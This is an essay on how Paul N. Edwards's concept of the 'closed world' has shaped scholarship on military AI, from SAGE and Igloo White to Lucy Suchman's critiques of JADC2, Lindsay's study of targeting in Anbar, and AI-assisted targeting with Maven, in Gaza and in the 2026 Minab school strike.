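# The influence of Paul N. Edwards's "closed world" on studies of military AI and critical AI studies

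## What did Edwards mean by a closed world?

*The Closed World* (1996), by the historian of technology Paul N. Edwards, examines how digital computers and American strategy shaped each other from the Second World War to the end of the Cold War. Edwards argued that American leaders, officers and engineers came to picture the world as a "closed world", one bounded system that a centre could watch, calculate and control, and that computers made this picture look achievable. Researchers who study military AI, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, have since taken up the phrase, as have scholars in critical AI studies, which examines the politics, history, labour and institutions behind AI systems. Some historians have objected to the phrase. It is unrelated to the "closed-world assumption" in logic and databases, the rule that a system treats any statement it cannot derive from its stored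 facts as false.

Edwards borrowed the phrase from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it in 1968 for a kind of setting in Shakespeare. The setting is a walled city, castle or house, and the action consists of attempts to break in or get out, as in a siege. In *The Closed World*, Edwards describes such a space as "a radically bounded scene of conflict", where every thought and action leads back to one central struggle. Edwards (1995) explains in the essay *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* that its opposite is a "green world". This is the critic Northrop Frye's term for a forest or meadow where people move about freely and where magic and nature override law and calculation, as in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. A closed world therefore has no exit and no room for any logic except that of the struggle and the reasoning that serves it.

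Edwards describes three political senses of the idea in *Eindämmung* ("containment"), a German-language summary of the book. The first closed world was the communist enemy's secretive and repressive society, which the United States undertook to hem in when President Truman announced his doctrine of containment in 1947. The second was the capitalist world, which needed a sealed defence against Soviet attack. The third was the whole globe. Americans came to treat every conflict, whether in Korea or in the Hollywood film industry, as part of a single fight between freedom and slavery. General Douglas MacArthur told senators in 1951 that he wanted to defend every place and that the United States had the capacity to do it.

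Edwards called everything that sustained this picture closed-world discourse, including metaphors, speeches, strategies, working practices and machines. A radar screen is as much a part of this discourse as a presidential address. Computers entered it in three ways. They were tools for air defence, satellite surveillance and missile guidance. They were metaphors, because people began to describe the mind as a kind of computer and the computer as a "giant brain". They were also political symbols of total oversight and of technical answers to complicated problems. The publisher's description of *The Closed World* makes the strong claim that readers can understand computers as tools only if they also grasp the other two roles.

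Nuclear weapons made the symbolic side matter more. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, neither superpower could expect to gain from a nuclear war. Planners could hardly rehearse one, so they worked with games, statistical analyses and computer models built on assumed rules of engagement. According to Edwards, a convincing simulated victory became a goal in its own right.

Edwards rejects the simpler explanation that the armed forces bought so many computers because computers were useful. In the book's second chapter, which a programmer's podcast, The Cache Flush's *The Closed World* (2023), reads in part, he argues that people in the 1940s still disagreed about what computers were for. Explaining the military's interest by the computers' usefulness therefore mistakes the result of that dispute for its cause. Most of the money did come from the military. Edwards cites the economist Kenneth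 Flamm's estimate that in 1950 the federal government spent $15–20 million on computer development and industry less than $5 million. But Edwards thought that civilians, rather than generals, proposed the military uses more often than not. His best evidence is an air-defence system.

### SAGE

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of radars and computers meant to defend North America against Soviet bombers. It grew out of a 1944 request from the US Navy to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a machine to control a flight simulator. In 1946 the project's leader, Jay Forrester, decided to build the machine around a digital computer, Whirlwind. Whirlwind had to work in real time because a simulator has to respond to the pilot at once. Nearly all other digital computers at the time were used for scientific calculation. Speed and reliability were expensive,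 and by 1948 the Navy was losing interest. Forrester's group wrote a 15-year, $2 billion plan for using computers in air defence, missile guidance, logistics and command and control (how commanders receive information and direct forces).

In 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. The US Air Force, suddenly under public pressure to defend the country, turned to another MIT professor, George Valley. He needed a machine that could work out the position and speed of aircraft from radar reports, and he found Whirlwind. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture with two SAGE veterans, Edwards called what followed "mutual orientation", in which the engineers taught the Air Force what computers could do and the Air Force's money turned the engineers towards air defence. The officers needed some persuading, because their secret doctrine of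 "prompt use" meant bombing Soviet aircraft on the ground before they could attack, which left little need for an air-defence system.

An Air Force film shown at the lecture follows an interception from start to finish:

1. Long-range radars detect every aircraft in a sector and send the data to a direction centre.
2. The computer there calculates each aircraft's path and displays it as a track on the operators' screens.
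3. Tracking operators pass unidentified tracks to an identification section, which judges whether they are hostile.
4. Senior staff assign a hostile track to a weapons director, who decides whether to send up fighters and gives the job to an intercept director.
5. The computer guides the fighters to the meeting point and, after the battle, back to base.

Les Earnest, who worked on this last part, recalled that the guidance went to pilots by voice radio at first and later by an automatic link to a cockpit display. Edwards adds that the fighter flew itself to the target area unless the pilot intervened. People still decided who was hostile and whether to attack, but they did so in a windowless concrete building, from a picture of the sky the computer drew. This is why Edwards treats the SAGE control room as the archetypal closed-world space.

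The first centre began work in 1958 and all 23 sectors were running by 1961. Edwards puts the cost at $5–12 billion in the German summary and at $4–12 billion in the lecture, where he says the total is hard to calculate. By his account, SAGE provided very little defence. An enemy could easily have jammed it, and in the lecture he says its builders fudged many of the tests. By the time it was complete, intercontinental missiles had arrived, and it was no use against them. The Air Force also put most of the centres on bomber bases, without underground bunkers, where they would have been among the first things a Soviet strike destroyed. Edwards infers that the bomber command expected to strike first and never thought it would need the centres. Earnest, who had helped to build SAGE, gave the same audience a similar verdict, calling it "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem".

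SAGE has a chapter to itself partly because it worked very well for the computer industry. IBM earned about $500 million from it in the 1950s. The project produced or developed magnetic-core memory, graphic displays and data transmission over telephone lines, and it produced a large share of the country's programmers. It was also a template for later command-and-control projects, of which Edwards counts some 25. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a dissertation on air defence and nuclear command, likewise finds that most of the Air Force's nearly two dozen such systems descended from SAGE in some fashion. The Air Force, which had resisted computers, became their chief advocate in the armed forces.

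The book takes its argument from the remaining reason, which is that the attempt to shield the country, in Edwards's view, relieved a feeling of helplessness whether or not the shield would have worked. In the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, he called SAGE "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense". He compares it with the Ground Observer Corps of the same years, in which up to 305,000 volunteers watched the sky through binoculars and telephoned in reports that commanders ignored. He thinks the Corps's real purpose was public relations. As evidence that the dream did not depend on SAGE itself, he points to its return in 1983 as President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), a plan for a computer-controlled shield against missiles. Its return is good evidence that the idea still appealed to the people who paid for weapons, but weaker evidence about how safe SAGE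 made anyone feel in 1958.

### Igloo White

Edwards's main example of a closed world in action is Operation Igloo White, which, unlike SAGE, was used in combat. From 1967 to 1972, it aimed to stop trucks carrying North Vietnamese supplies south through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The fullest check on his account is *Igloo White* (2004), an Air & Space Forces Association article by John T. Correll, a former editor of Air Force Magazine.

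The system started with about 20,000 battery-powered sensors. Aircraft dropped most of them along the trail in strings of five or six. Some hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations, and a few detected sweat and urine chemically. Their signals were too weak to reach the control centre, so aircraft circled overhead day and night to relay them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, then the largest building in Southeast Asia. Two IBM computers there stored maps of the trail and the location of each sensor. A passing convoy appeared on the screens as a white "worm" moving across a map grid. In the passage of the book that Constant's *The Closed World* reproduces, the computers calculate the worm's speed and direction, the centre radios coordinates to F-4 jets, and the jets' own computers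 steer them to the right square of the map. The centre could also release the bombs, and the pilot might only watch the jungle explode. The process normally took no more than five minutes.

Correll's account for the Air & Space Forces Association describes more human involvement. An airborne command post controlled the strikes, as it did other strikes in Laos. The crews of the relay aircraft analysed the signals themselves in case the link or a computer failed, and they did the work by hand on stretches of the trail beyond the relay's range. The most effective truck-killers were AC-130 gunships, which carried their own sensors and mostly found their own targets. The system could respond in five minutes when circumstances allowed. But Correll confirms that crews who bombed on sensor data were attacking places rather than things they could see, which matters more to Edwards. An Air Force general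 told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate individual trucks, so the aircraft covered the whole zone with bombs.

The North Vietnamese worked out what the system could detect and set off false alarms by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. Wind, thunder and frogs also triggered it. Entire routes had no sensors, and at the height of the bombing North Vietnam was building a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 its tanks came all the way down the trail undetected and appeared in South Vietnam.

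Edwards writes that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. Correll's seasonal figures add up to about that number, but they include damaged trucks and cover all strikes on the trail, whether or not a sensor had found the target.

| Dry season | Trucks the Air Force reported destroyed or damaged |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–69 | 6,000 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 |
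| Total | 36,000 |

Few people in Washington believed these numbers. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that officials generally discounted them by about 30 percent, and that the previous year's total exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent. The first discount would leave about 25,000 trucks and the second about 9,000. Correll calls the 75 percent formula arbitrary and cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam was importing from its allies. So Edwards is right that official claims and independent estimates were far apart, but he is too quick to treat the official claims as fantasy.

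Two of his other details look doubtful. He describes sensors shaped like animal droppings, but according to Correll, the planners cancelled a dog-dropping design when they learned there were no dogs on the trail. He also puts the cost at nearly $1 billion a year, but the only comparable figure in Correll's article is Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's forecast of about $1 billion for a larger barrier that included Igloo White.

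Neither error affects Edwards's argument, and the operation's origins somewhat strengthen it. A Harvard law professor suggested a barrier, and in the summer of 1966 the Jasons, a group of 47 university scientists, worked out a version with sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the civilians' plan, but McNamara went ahead anyway. Within a few years, Air Force officers were boasting to reporters that they had wired the trail like a pinball machine. Much the same had happened with SAGE. Edwards saw Igloo White as a small-scale example of the American approach to Vietnam, which was remote and centralised and relied on an abstract picture of events instead of the events themselves, with statistics offered as proof that it was working.

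### Artificial intelligence in the book

Edwards places artificial intelligence in the same history. According to the chapter excerpted in The Cache Flush, AI was pure research with no immediate commercial use for more than two decades, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) supplied as much as 80 percent of its annual funding. Edwards also wrote of "strong, concrete connections" between the closed world of American global power and the "microworlds" used in much early AI. These were small artificial domains, such as a table of toy blocks, in which a program could have a complete list of the objects and of the moves it could make. The funding is documented, but the link between microworlds and American power is an interpretation, since a researcher might have chosen toy blocks only because anything larger was too hard.

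DARPA made the connection explicit in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing Initiative a few months after Reagan proposed his missile shield. ARPA had funded AI as pure research, but the new programme was meant to direct AI, chip manufacture and parallel computing towards military goals, and its proposals included autonomous weapons. Edwards points to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed parts of both the initiative and the missile shield, as a sign that computer experts had become an organised political force.

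## How has the concept been used to analyse military AI?

Lucy Suchman builds directly on Edwards's concept in *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022, in print 2023), where she argues that the Pentagon's spending on AI has revived closed-world discourse. Suchman was a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, sat on its board from 1982 to 1990, and worked for two decades at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

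Suchman's account starts in the 1990s, when the American armed forces shifted their focus from a rival superpower to insurgents and terrorists and built networks of sensors to find them. Collecting data proved easier than making it useful to commanders. Officials and technology executives then offered AI as the way to handle the surplus, and so as a means of "reclosing the world", in Suchman's phrase. She calls their vision a technopolitical imaginary, a shared picture of the future that joins a technology to a political order and guides investment in both. Her main objection is that buyers of this software assume the world is full of ready-made facts, including who the enemy is, and that the only difficulty is separating those facts from noise. Suchman thinks the supposed noise includes the local loyalties and ambiguities that determine whether someone is an enemy.

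Edwards's history ends with the Cold War, so for the years after 2001 Suchman relies on the anthropologist Joseph Masco's *The Theater of Operations* (2014). Masco compares the National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council, with the measures that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both times the government named a new danger, set up institutions to fight it, used fear to mobilise the public, and announced a new way of life rather than a war that would end. Masco adds that the counterterror state helps to produce the disasters it prepares for, because drone strikes and covert action provoke retaliation and new arms races. Suchman's boldest claim, that the pursuit of closure causes destruction, builds on this idea.

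### Boyd's loop and Endsley's awareness

Suchman finds the closed world in two models that military writers often use. One is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his experience as a fighter pilot. The other is situational awareness, which Mica Endsley, later the Air Force's chief scientist, defined in 1995 as perceiving surrounding objects and events, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

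In a 1997 report for the Air Force, Endsley and her colleagues presented situational awareness as a more detailed version of "observe" and "orient". They wanted American forces to have frequently updated information from anywhere on the globe and direct links from "sensor to shooter". They also described how a skilled person decides quickly, by comparing the scene with a stock of remembered types, picking the best fit and taking the action associated with it. Suchman argues that once decisions look like pattern matching, a pattern-matching machine looks like the obvious remedy when there is too much data for people to handle. However, a best-fit method can return an answer even when none of the stored types is right.

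Boyd fits her account less well than Endsley does, because he explicitly warned against closed systems of thought. In his 1976 essay *Destruction and Creation*, he argued that people who only refine their concepts from the inside will drift further from reality. He drew on Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and on the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder grows in a closed system. His remedy was to break up old concepts and build new ones from the pieces and from fresh observation. He also used Heisenberg to show that observers disturb what they observe, which comes close to Suchman's complaint that soldiers help create the situations they believe they are only watching.

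Suchman does not cite the essay, but she avoids caricaturing Boyd. She reports the strategist Chet Richards's point that Boyd never meant the loop to be a simple four-step circle. She also reproduces Boyd's 1996 diagram, in which culture, inheritance and experience shape orientation, and action can follow from orientation without an explicit decision. She contrasts this with Boyd's wish for a common outlook across a whole force, which would ideally let the force act as one with hardly any orders.

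Her reading holds for the simple circle that Endsley's report attributed to Boyd, but not for Boyd's theory of knowledge. Boyd's loop is still closed in the sense that Edwards took from Shakespeare criticism. A pilot can revise any belief about how the enemy will behave, but the loop has no step for asking whether this person should be his enemy or for leaving the fight.

### The commission and JADC2

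Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as co-chair. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, the intelligence agencies and universities with large Pentagon contracts. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that AI would cut decision times from minutes to seconds and strain human cognition. It concluded that the United States must develop autonomous weapons.

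Suchman regards this argument as circular, because automation creates the speed that makes more automation necessary. She adds that the commissioners treated every known weakness of AI as a reason to spend more on it, and that they had an interest in the spending. But an arms race can be real even if it is circular, since American forces would have to face a rival's faster weapons regardless of who began the race. Suchman calls for diplomacy and demilitarisation, but she does not work through what a rival would do if the United States held back.

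At a meeting in January 2021, Work explained the commission's aims in Boyd's terms. He said that orientation was the crucial step and that AI could help make a commander's "perceived reality" equal "actual reality". He guaranteed that the tools would be right more often than people facing an overwhelming amount of data. Boyd's essay gives a reason for doubt, since he thought no fixed set of concepts could match reality for long.

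Suchman's main example of the new closed world is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan, begun in 2019, to link every sensor to every weapon on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Officials promised that software would combine the data and offer commanders a choice of preferred options. Suchman noticed that officials could describe little of this. In April 2021, Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler said they were still working to define the plan's "North Star". The armed services were running experiments, but the organisers had designated the targets beforehand. Such experiments can show how fast a network passes on a target, but not whether it would have picked the right one.

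The Pentagon has since put "Combined" in front of the name, to include allies. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that the Pentagon had announced a first working version. A year later, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, stressed that the plan is a concept and not a system. After six years, the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation, and the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress. Some analysts still had to copy data by hand between systems. Excessive secrecy was blocking data sharing, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the problem. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

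The plan is still active in 2026, and The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of cooperation with allies. The Army is meanwhile introducing its own network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In August, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) asked for better information on the network's schedule and cost. In September, Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reported that the corps was the first unit to replace an older network with the prototype under a new fielding process. Two divisions had already experimented with the prototype for more than a year.

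This record of missed goals is consistent with Suchman's view that total integration is a fantasy that persists despite its failures. It is equally consistent with GAO's view that integration is worth having but the Pentagon has managed it badly. The record cannot show which view is right, because the Pentagon would miss its goals whether integration was impossible or just badly managed.

A network of many units also looks different from the control rooms in Edwards's book. One way to describe the change comes from the war theorist Antoine Bousquet, who divides the history of modern warfare into stages by the science that armies borrowed from, starting with clockwork and engines. *Cyberneticizing the American war machine* (Bousquet, 2008) covers the Cold War, when planners used cybernetics (the study of feedback and control) to make war orderly and predictable. Bousquet applies the phrase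 "closed world" to this stage. He calls the next stage "chaoplexic", from chaos and complexity. E-International Relations summarises it as a preference for networks and decentralised forces that organise themselves from below. In *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (Swedish Defence University, 2022), Bousquet said that this stage was still under way.

If Bousquet is right, Suchman is applying a Cold War concept to armed forces that have moved on. She thinks they have changed less, and that the network extends the old model of a single soldier who takes in information and responds, and works only if everyone shares the same picture of the situation. JADC2 has features of both stages, since it spreads the ability to strike across many units but still depends on a common pool of data. The disagreement matters most for what one expects to go wrong. Bousquet found two faults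 in the American system in Vietnam: information got stuck in the hierarchy, and what did get through sometimes gave a false picture of the war. A network may fix the first fault, but it would only spread false information faster.

### Hitting a target and choosing one

Much of Suchman's case depends on distinguishing between hitting what a weapon is aimed at and aiming it at the right target, both of which people call precision. She drew this distinction in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), before her article on the closed world. There she quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who observed that being able to destroy precisely whomever you wish does not make you better at telling who is a legitimate target.

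Suchman's best example is an airstrike near Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009, which she takes from a study by the legal scholar Christiane Wilke. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks from NATO. The trucks had got stuck on a sandbank, and a large crowd had gathered round them. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, watched through grainy video from a B-1 bomber. When the bomber left to refuel, he could get more aircraft only by declaring an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy, so he declared one, although there were no troops at the site. The pilots of the F-15E jets that arrived repeatedly questioned the order. A German air controller told them that, according to intelligence, everybody there was hostile. The strike killed more than 100 people, and Suchman thinks the great majority would arguably count as civilians under the laws of war.

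The weapon worked at Kunduz, but the crowd had been misidentified. Better cameras might have shown Klein more of the crowd, but they could not have shown him why people had come. Kunduz also bears on Bousquet's division, because decentralised authority did not prevent the mistake. Officers on the ground, rather than a distant headquarters, made the fatal judgement, even though the commander of NATO forces, General Stanley McChrystal, had ordered restraint in the use of airstrikes.

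Robert Work would draw a different lesson from a case like this. At a public meeting of the commission in February 2021, he cited a Center for Naval Analyses study of, he thought, almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. Misidentification had caused half of the strikes on non-combatants and other prohibited targets, and humans had made the error every time. Work said that humans make mistakes all the time in battle and that AI might make fewer, so fewer civilians would die and fewer soldiers would be killed by their own side. He called this a hypothesis still "to be proven", and concluded that there was a moral imperative at least to pursue it. He also argued that autonomous weapons would be lawful, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate weapons and nobody would design these to be indiscriminate. He accepted that the military would have to test them and learn their limits.

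Work's argument is stronger than Suchman allows. He compares AI with how people actually perform in combat, so AI does not have to be perfect for him to be right, and he asks only that the military try it. The legal part of his argument is weaker, because a weapon can fail to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever its designers intended.

Suchman replies that Work treats human failure as a reason for automation without explaining how machines would avoid it. Automated systems learn from categories and records that people made. She cites a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Software trained on such records would learn this rule and look accurate when tested against the same records. Labellers preparing drone images for Maven, the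 Pentagon's AI project, similarly had a category called "ISIS pickup truck". In a March 2026 lecture described in the University of Texas iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026), Suchman pointed out that although anyone can recognise the truck, nothing about the truck itself makes it an ISIS truck.

Work and Suchman are partly discussing different mistakes. Image recognition may well do better than a soldier who mistakes a shovel for a rifle. But no improvement in image recognition will correct the mistake of an analyst who sees a man clearly and lists him as a militant because of whom he travels with. Work did not say how many of the errors in Afghanistan were of each kind. Suchman shows how AI could inherit human mistakes, but she gives no error rates for people or machines, so she does not show that AI would make as many mistakes as people do.

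The most useful field evidence comes from the journalist Azmat Khan, whose investigation Suchman discusses in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). Khan and her team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reports that airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018 had killed civilians, and she spent five years investigating on the ground. She found that the military had repeatedly failed to detect civilians before strikes and to investigate afterwards, and that death rates far exceeded the official ones. Her findings support Work's premise that people often get targets wrong. They also make his hypothesis very hard to test, because judging whether AI chooses targets better than people do requires reliable records of whom the strikes killed.

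### Gaza

*The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* applies the same distinction to two Israeli systems that the journalist Yuval Abraham described, citing intelligence sources. Habsora ("the Gospel") uses surveillance data to produce targets faster, including high-rise homes and public buildings. Lavender gives each person in a population database a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resemble those of known fighters in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked about 37,000 people as probable militants. One source told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists.

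Suchman says the bombardment of Gaza has shown the claim that AI makes targeting more precise to be tragically false. But she also quotes the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". An army with that priority is not testing whether AI can make targeting more accurate. The bombardment is better evidence for another of her points, that the case for AI targeting has shifted from sparing civilians to producing targets faster.

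None of this work openly draws on Edwards. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* traces the idea of automated war back to Igloo White but never mentions him or the closed world. Nor does Suchman's essay "Injurious Orders and the Question of Data", in Allen, Prainsack and Suchman's *Re-Engaging Technoscience in and beyond Science and Technology Studies* (2025). In it, she examines a Pentagon diagram of JADC2 in which data stream in from beyond the left-hand edge, as if they existed before anyone chose what to record. She also reproduces the numbered grid that the Israeli military laid over a map of Gaza to monitor and control people's movements. A bounded territory under constant surveillance is close to what Edwards described, and he evidently saw a connection, because he recommended the essay as reading for a talk he gave in Turin in May 2026 on whether his book applies to military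 AI.

Suchman returned to the concept by name in autumn 2025, in a lecture that the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced as *Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence*. The abstract credits Edwards and applies the concept to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), but does not mention Gaza.

### Closure as a cause of destruction

In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman argues that the closed world is an illusion, and concludes that the aspiration to closure is itself the source of the continued destructiveness of American interventions and of the new enemies they create. Her evidence is official documents, speeches and close studies of particular strikes. The documents can show what officials wanted and promised, and a study like Wilke's can show how the word "hostile" led to a particular bombing. But to show that the wars would have been shorter or less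 deadly without the aspiration, Suchman would need a comparison, perhaps with similar campaigns by armies that had no such ambitions, and she does not make one.

The events she describes also had other causes. Klein got his aircraft by reporting a fight that was not happening. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, commanders had raised the limits on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill, and Habsora then supplied enough targets for them to use the higher limits.

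Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, offer a rival explanation in an article whose main text does not mention Edwards. They blame military institutions that pursue efficiency for its own sake and mistake it for progress towards winning. In Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, the United States and its allies sent out Human Terrain Teams to gather the cultural knowledge that sensors miss. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that commanders largely set the teams' work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over, because it did not fit the way the institution handled information. They add that the lost knowledge "may or may not have been crucial to victory". The example supports a more modest version of Suchman's conclusion, in which pursuing a complete, measurable picture makes wrongful killings more likely by pushing out other kinds of knowledge. Masco's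 idea that strikes create new enemies is also plausible, but testing it would require comparing recruitment or attacks in places that were bombed and places that were not.

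## Do studies of real targeting support the concept?

Unlike Suchman, the political scientist Jon Lindsay watched targeting from the inside, and his observations support only part of Edwards's picture. He served in 2007–08 as a US Navy reservist with a special operations task force in Anbar, a province in western Iraq. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) draws on six months at headquarters, where he followed more than 200 raids. The unit captured more than 300 people in these raids. He could not make recordings in classified rooms, so he relied on what he saw while doing his job.

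Lindsay's job was "tribal engagement", coordinating contacts with local leaders and civil projects. By late 2007 al-Qaeda had largely lost its hold on the province, and the roughly 30,000 Marines there were focusing on security and reconstruction. The task force of about 400 people, led by Navy SEALs, still preferred raids. Lindsay argued for other kinds of mission, often without success, and he warns that his position gave him a bias of his own.

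### A unit without a central picture

Lindsay cites *The Closed World* to contrast the task force with a nuclear command centre, where one air-defence plot showed everybody the same situation. The task force had no such plot. Its staff kept their own maps, slides and spreadsheets on several computers at each desk, and freely copied and altered one another's files. The file server held more than a million files, and about half of the 526 that arrived on an average day were duplicates. One analyst entered farm animals as "persons" in his diagram of an insurgent network to track the sheep a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. Staff filed drone video under the name of whichever target they were watching at the time, so nobody could later search it by place.

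Lindsay calls this "data friction", a term from Edwards's later book on climate science, *A Vast Machine* (2010). It covers the time, effort and attention people spend collecting, checking and moving data, and the errors introduced along the way. Lindsay found that friction helped the unit get what it wanted, even though it should have been an obstacle. This happened because people mostly repaired the data routes that led to raids and left the rest broken.

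The SEALs who ran informants, for example, often talked with them about local politics, but they passed on names and kept the political information in a separate system or never wrote it down. Once an analyst had put a name on a PowerPoint "target intelligence package", colleagues could no longer see the doubts behind it, and questioning it became harder as they put more work into the hunt. The commander turned down missions mostly because of the risk to American troops, and less often because the intelligence was weak. Staff logged each completed raid in a spreadsheet with no column for the target's name, so they could not easily check whether they had caught that person. The top names on the target list at the start of the deployment were still there at the end.

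Headquarters in Anbar mostly approved targets that its units had already chosen, which contradicts Edwards on the role of a centre. But the unit was closed in another of Edwards's senses. The records it kept in good order were about people to capture or kill, much as every action in a besieged castle leads back to the siege. The unit also had few ways of learning that the war outside had changed.

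Lindsay himself does not make this second comparison. He blames the SEALs' culture and their freedom to pick their own missions, and writes that technology "did not create this problem" but enabled and amplified it. If he is right, a military unit can close itself off without a computer at its centre, and a better computer would not open it up.

Lindsay studied only one poorly resourced unit, which was imitating the Joint Special Operations Command, whose raids may have worked better. He suspects that the unit did little damage to al-Qaeda, but he had no way to measure the damage. He also suggests that drone strikes may be easier to supervise than raids, because crews far from the target depend on digital records that lawyers and senior officials can inspect. That would be hard to reconcile with a conclusion from Igloo White that distance and central control cause the mistakes.

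### Maven

The Pentagon's Maven project was in part an attempt to end the fragmentation that Lindsay described. Robert Work set it up in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the video from drones. After more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against their company's contract, Google gave it up, and the data-analysis company Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a writer who had written a book on Maven recalled that the man who took the idea to Palantir wanted one digital map with white dots, where an operator could click on a dot, take its coordinates and target it. The writer called this "a kind of Google Earth for war". Such a map is much closer to Edwards's control room than anything in Anbar.

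According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status, and Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A researcher at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls it the US military's most widely fielded AI tool for supporting decisions.

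In *Kill Chain*, the writer Kevin Baker (2026) pieces together how Maven works from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material. The title is the military's name for the steps between detecting a target and striking it. Operators used to move data by hand between eight or nine systems, and Maven lets them use all of these from one screen. Image-recognition software picks out possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. With three clicks, an operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across the screen through columns, one for each stage of the process. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer chooses from the ranking. Depending on who is using it, the system then sends the plan to another officer for approval or directly to be carried out.

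### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of those killed were young girls. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the death toll at 175 or more, while Amnesty International USA puts it at over 150 and attributes the attack to American Tomahawk missiles.

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike (recounted in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the deaths to an American "targeting error". The Pentagon has been much slower to explain the error. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that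 a fuller investigation began in March, but that by July the Pentagon had released no results and had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

Baker and Lindsay both trace the error to an old record. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Baker writes that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified it as military, and that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Lindsay (2026), in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, says the building had become a school by 2016, with a playground and new walls between it and the base. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

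Baker argues that nobody looked because of the speed of targeting. In a series of Army exercises called Scarlet Dragon, twenty soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had done in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of the twenty operators 72 seconds per decision.

However, 72 seconds was a goal in an exercise, and nobody has shown that it was the pace in Iran. By Baker's count, American forces struck 6,000 targets in the first three weeks, an average of about twelve an hour. Lindsay says the military was trying to hit 1,000 on the first day, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, twenty operators on duty around the clock would each have had nearly half an hour per target, though the real number of operators could have been quite different and a single target can require several decisions.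 Baker also quotes a former senior defence official who said the building had been on a target list for years. So a rush in February may have removed the last chance to catch the mistake, but it does not explain why analysts missed it in the quieter years before.

Baker has better evidence that time for doubt matters in general. He cites a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the American-led air operations centre in 2003, where British officers led some of the shifts. These officers followed stricter rules and reviewed the risks again before approving a strike. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on their shifts. His comparison does not separate the stricter rules from the slower pace, however, so the rules alone might explain the result. Baker's other example from that war is Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, who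 recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target. Baker attributes this to haste, but the intelligence was bad, and a slower team using it might also have missed.

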